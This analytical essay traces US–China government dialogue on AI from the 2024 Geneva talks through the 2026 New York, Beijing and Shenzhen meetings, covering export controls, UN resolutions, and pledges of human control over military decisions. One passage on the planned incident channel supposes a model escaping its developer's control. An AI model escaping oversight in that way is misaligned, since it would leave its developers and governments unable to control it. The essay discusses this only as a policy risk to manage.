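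Singer's explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for both the published complaints and the attendees' later frustration. But it separates safety from access too sharply. The Chinese delegation described how China governs AI risks, and the readout protests restrictions only after two sentences on principles and global rules. It also presents China's governance measures and its efforts to spread AI through the economy in one sentence, as parts of a single policy. Chinese officials may have thought that everything they discussed that day, including chips, was relevant to the subject of the meeting.

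## From the Geneva channel to the talks led by He Lifeng in 2026

In the summer of 2024 a second round of the Geneva dialogue seemed likely. Jake Sullivan met Wang Yi in Beijing at the end of August, and China's account of their talks included a plan to hold another round on AI in due course, but no date. Beijing evidently wanted to keep the channel open. In July it had suspended talks with Washington on arms control and non-proliferation to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, but it had not suspended the AI dialogue. If the MFA's arms control department had led the delegation in Geneva, the AI talks might have stopped as well.

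### The UN resolutions and Lima

The two countries supported each other's AI proposals at the United Nations that year. On 21 March the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which China and more than 100 other countries co-sponsored. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI.

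This support required little of either government, because General Assembly resolutions are not binding. The Chinese text also called for fair and non-discriminatory business conditions, which China could quote against the chip controls, but the United States could support it without changing any export rules.

Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society's July 2026 roadmap calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. It was a statement of principle, with no way to check whether either side kept to it.

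Little public evidence links Lima to Geneva. The White House began the AI passage in its summary of the Lima meeting by mentioning the two UN resolutions and a dialogue it called "candid and constructive", the words Watson had used about Geneva. The Biden administration therefore presented the Geneva talks as groundwork for what the presidents said about AI risk in general. The nuclear commitment came in a separate sentence, and neither government had mentioned nuclear weapons in its Geneva readout. Sullivan and Wang, who prepared the presidents' meetings, are more likely than Yang's delegation to have settled the commitment's wording.

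### Why no second round followed

Biden left office on 20 January 2025 without a second round of talks, and more than a year passed before the Trump administration agreed to its own. The Asia Society blames the lapse mainly on staffing by generalists. In its roadmap, however, it also accepts that mistrust and strategic competition are fundamental, and notes that the leaders of the American bureaucracy change whenever the president does.

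The dispute over export controls gave Beijing little reason to hurry. On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips, and added about 140 companies to its trade blacklist. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and other electronics. But the controls cannot have been enough to end the dialogue, because Washington had tightened them a month before the Woodside summit and did so again three days before Trump and Xi discussed AI in November 2026.

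The change of administration better explains why the dialogue did not continue. Biden and Xi had needed six months to get from their Woodside summit to the Geneva talks, and after Sullivan's August visit Biden had less than five months left in office, including an election. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI race, and by April the two countries had raised tariffs on each other above 100 percent. A government with these priorities was unlikely to continue Biden's dialogue on AI risk, whoever had taken part in it.

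Technical specialists would also have been exposed to political interference. The US AI Safety Institute, the kind of body the Asia Society wanted in the talks, continued under a new name. But in April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. Two months later, officials reportedly told the renamed institute to pause publishing its model evaluations.

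The staffing argument is more convincing as an explanation of why nobody in Washington kept the channel going. NSC staff usually leave with the president they serve, and Seth Center's post at the State Department also disappeared. The main Chinese bodies remained in place, but by 2025 the United States no longer had officials whose job was to ask for a second meeting.

### The restart in Beijing

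Trump and Xi agreed on new talks during Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China announced the agreement first. On 19 May, MFA spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had decided their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo said the two countries, as "two leading AI powers", needed to promote the technology's development and improve its governance. He put development before governance, as Chinese officials had in 2023 and 2024.

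Washington had issued no matching statement by the time the Asia Society published its roadmap, which the Asia Society took as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready. Trump's dislike of AI regulation may better explain this, since announcing talks on AI risk would have invited questions about new rules. Chinese commentators were more enthusiastic. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) argued that the summit had brought AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue between the two countries.

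The Beijing summit also produced a Board of Trade, through which the two governments would negotiate tariff cuts. According to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the board was meant for "non-sensitive goods" and appeared to leave advanced chips, AI and export controls "outside the room". In July, however, Reuters reported that the two governments planned to discuss AI in September, before Xi visited the United States. They planned to cover the risks of frontier models and the tensions created by the race to build them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

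### He Lifeng and Bessent in New York

The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng, a member of the Politburo, led the Chinese delegation. Until 2023 he headed the NDRC, one of the six bodies that later sent officials to Geneva. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and brought Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. He Lifeng and Bessent had been negotiating over tariffs since May 2025.

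Chinese officials disclosed very little about the discussion. The Xinhua report carried as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI talks in one sentence at the end, after the economic and trade issues. Four days later, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong said the two sides had held "their first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultation mechanism, which had just completed its eighth round. The headline of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) begins without that qualification, which gives the impression that the Geneva meeting never happened. The ministry's claim is accurate only for the trade mechanism. Its wording suggests that Beijing was starting a new series of talks instead of continuing the one Yang had opened.

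The negotiators seem to have covered little ground in New York. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that a Chinese participant in the negotiations said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to discuss specific questions in November.

### The Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of their meeting, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). When the visit ended, the two governments nevertheless announced agreements to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents.

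The White House called the first of these the US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. "Super intelligence" was the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, although researchers normally use the term for systems far more capable than people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use the new term. However, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout, and the MFA said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, as reported in CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The two governments were closer on timing, with the White House expecting the next meeting by November and Xinhua reporting that it would be in November.

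Bessent had pressed for the incident channel in New York, and some commentators compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. If a model escaped its developer's control or otherwise caused serious damage, the channel would let one government warn the other before it mistook the event for an attack. Officials would need to know in advance what to report, how fast and to whom. Berkowitz noted that the governments had not explained what kinds of incident would qualify. Seven weeks later they still had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

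Yuyuan Tantian suggested filling these gaps in order. The two sides would first agree on categories of risk, including what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The third proposal, a political one, was that China should take a full part in discussions of AI governance and that more countries should have a voice. The account also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could build trust with China while the federal government moved slowly. These proposals were not official policy, but they were more concrete than anything China published about Geneva in 2024.

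### A vice premier and a trade track

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese leader | Yang Tao, an MFA director-general | He Lifeng, a vice premier |
| American leaders | Tarun Chhabra (NSC) and Seth Center (State Department) | Scott Bessent (Treasury), with Jamieson Greer |
| Setting | A separate meeting on AI | Part of the eighth round of trade consultations |
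| Chinese bodies | Six, which the White House listed | No list in the Xinhua report |
| What followed | No date for another meeting | The presidents announced a dialogue and an incident channel within a week |

The MFA had a much smaller public role than in 2024, when it led the delegation and announced the agenda. On 8 October 2026, when a reporter asked about the next AI meeting, the ministry's spokesperson referred the question to the responsible Chinese department. Spokespeople often do this, so the answer is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the Commerce Ministry's remark in September that follow-up work would continue under the trade mechanism. Xinhua announced the new dialogue without saying who would lead it for China, but on this evidence He Lifeng was the most likely choice.

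China gained much from the change. As a vice premier, He Lifeng outranked the ministries involved and could settle disputes between, for example, the NDRC and MIIT, which Yang could not. His counterpart, Bessent, had access to the US president, and their meetings already had momentum. The Commerce Ministry, absent from Geneva, had become the public voice of the talks. He and Bessent were far better placed than the diplomats of 2024 to negotiate any exchange of safety commitments for access to chips.

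The same arrangement also has disadvantages. AI is now negotiated alongside tariffs and farm goods, and a dispute over either could interrupt the AI talks, much as the Taiwan arms sales interrupted the nuclear talks in 2024. The trade truce between the two countries was due to expire in January 2027. Expertise is another weakness. Before the New York talks, the Asia Society warned that the Treasury was not traditionally a major player in AI and that Bessent's small staff would struggle to coordinate the agencies that were. The Chinese regulators who check models before release may have advised He, but no published account places them at the talks.

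The Asia Society also predicted that the agency each government put in charge of the dialogue would show how that government understood the problem. By that measure, both had come to treat AI as part of their economic relationship. This approach suits chips and commercial models better than weapons, which neither country's trade ministry controls.

### What the Shenzhen summit produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in a speech in New York that the meeting would advance the new dialogue, whose purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*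 (2026). American officials had also listed domestic AI testing as a topic for the Geneva talks, but Bessent proposed a regular exchange.

The summit's best-known result, an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI, rests on Trump's own description. He told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi thought it was good "to have at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement but acknowledges that no working framework exists. The remark was a change of tone from September, when Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. But on the same day as the NBC remark, he also said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation that would suppress the technology and would not allow it.

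China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said AI should always remain under human control, a principle from the initiative he announced in 2023. It also reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", which he listed with farm products and energy.

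The day after the summit, Bessent described a more substantial agreement, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This would go well beyond Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. In the same interview, however, he also spoke of "major" military actions and operations, a much narrower category, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A missile defence system that fires at one incoming missile might break the first version but comply with the second. The Xinhua report contains neither version, so for now the agreement rests on an American official's description of a private conversation.

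Chips remained in dispute. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them. The Biden administration's rules had kept the H200 out of China. The Trump administration was more willing than Biden's to loosen or tighten the controls, but it made no new concession on them at the summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) contrasted the presidents' friendly manner with the unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls.

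### The session due in November

It is unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place. As of 5 December 2026, neither government appears to have published an account of one, and no known news report describes a session or names its participants. Bessent travelled to Shenzhen with Trump and could have discussed AI with Chinese officials there, but reports of the summit mention only the presidents' conversation. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month.

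The silence does not show whether the session took place, because China had said only one sentence about the New York talks. Officials may have met privately, or the session may have been postponed. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, so both governments had a reason to hold any announcement until then.

In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the incident channel the session was meant to discuss would be useful only after something had gone wrong. He said the two governments should therefore next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would be a step in that direction, though comparing tests is much easier than agreeing to require them.
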